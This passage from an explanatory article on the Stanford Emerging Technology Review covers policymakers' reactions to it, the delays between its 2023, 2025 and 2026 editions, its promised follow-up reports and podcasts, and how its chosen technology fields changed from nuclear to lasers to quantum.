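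The senators' praise is weak evidence because they gave it as guests at the project's own events. Warner was more informative when he said that he had no background in biotechnology but was "enthralled" by ideas about manufacturing with living cells, and mentioned talking to Drew Endy, SETR's professor in that field. Conversations with scientists may therefore do more than the written report to direct a politician's attention.

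Widom gave a less encouraging account at the 2026 launch. She recalled that about a third of officials' questions had been about AI two years earlier, and said that the figure now seemed to be 95 percent. The co-chairs had opened their 2023 list of surprising findings with the claim that biotechnology could change society as much as computing, and at the 2026 launch Widom was still urging her audience to read about it.

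### Keeping up with the technology

Axios reported in December 2023 that John Hennessy, a former Stanford president on the advisory board, had warned the organisers that an annual report would be too slow for policymakers. The co-chairs had promised annual updates, but there was no 2024 edition. According to the review's website, the organisers postponed production of the second report until a new administration was in office at the start of 2025.

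The delay made sense for the executive branch, because a report published in late 2024 would have reached many officials who were about to leave. It was less useful to members of Congress, state officials and companies. For over a year, the newest edition had an AI chapter from November 2023.

Other promised products were also slow to appear. More advanced reports on each of the ten fields were to follow "in the months ahead". But the four single-field pieces by professors in a list on the project's website, below the adviser profile *Hon. Jerry McNerney*, date from May to August 2026. They cover materials science, neuroscience, semiconductors and quantum technology. The website files them under news, so they may be shorter than the promised reports.

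A few podcasts came sooner. A directory entry for Stanford University's own SETR podcast gave a date of 14 December 2023 and showed two episodes when it was archived a year later. In 2025 the project produced a limited series called *The Interconnect* with the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank.

Nine of the ten fields have appeared in all three editions, apart from changes of name. The tenth was nuclear technologies in 2023, lasers in 2025 and quantum technologies in 2026. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives much the same reasons for the 2025 selection as for the first, which do not make clear why lasers, which date from 1960, deserved a chapter more than nuclear power. The strengths of Stanford's faculty may partly explain the choice. Siegfried Glenzer, whose speciality fitted the nuclear chapter, is a professor of photon science, the study of light and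 its uses.

Quantum technologies are easier to explain. By the 2026 launch, Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, was describing the large resources the government was devoting to the security problems these technologies raise.

Two other fields have new names in the 2026 edition: "Cryptography and Computer Security" and "Energy Technologies", which was previously "Sustainable Energy Technologies". The 2023 report described energy innovation as a key part of efforts to address climate change. At the 2026 launch, Steven Koonin, a senior fellow at Hoover, argued that the world had put sustainable energy ahead of reliable and affordable energy for thirty years, and called the climate threat "nowhere near existential".
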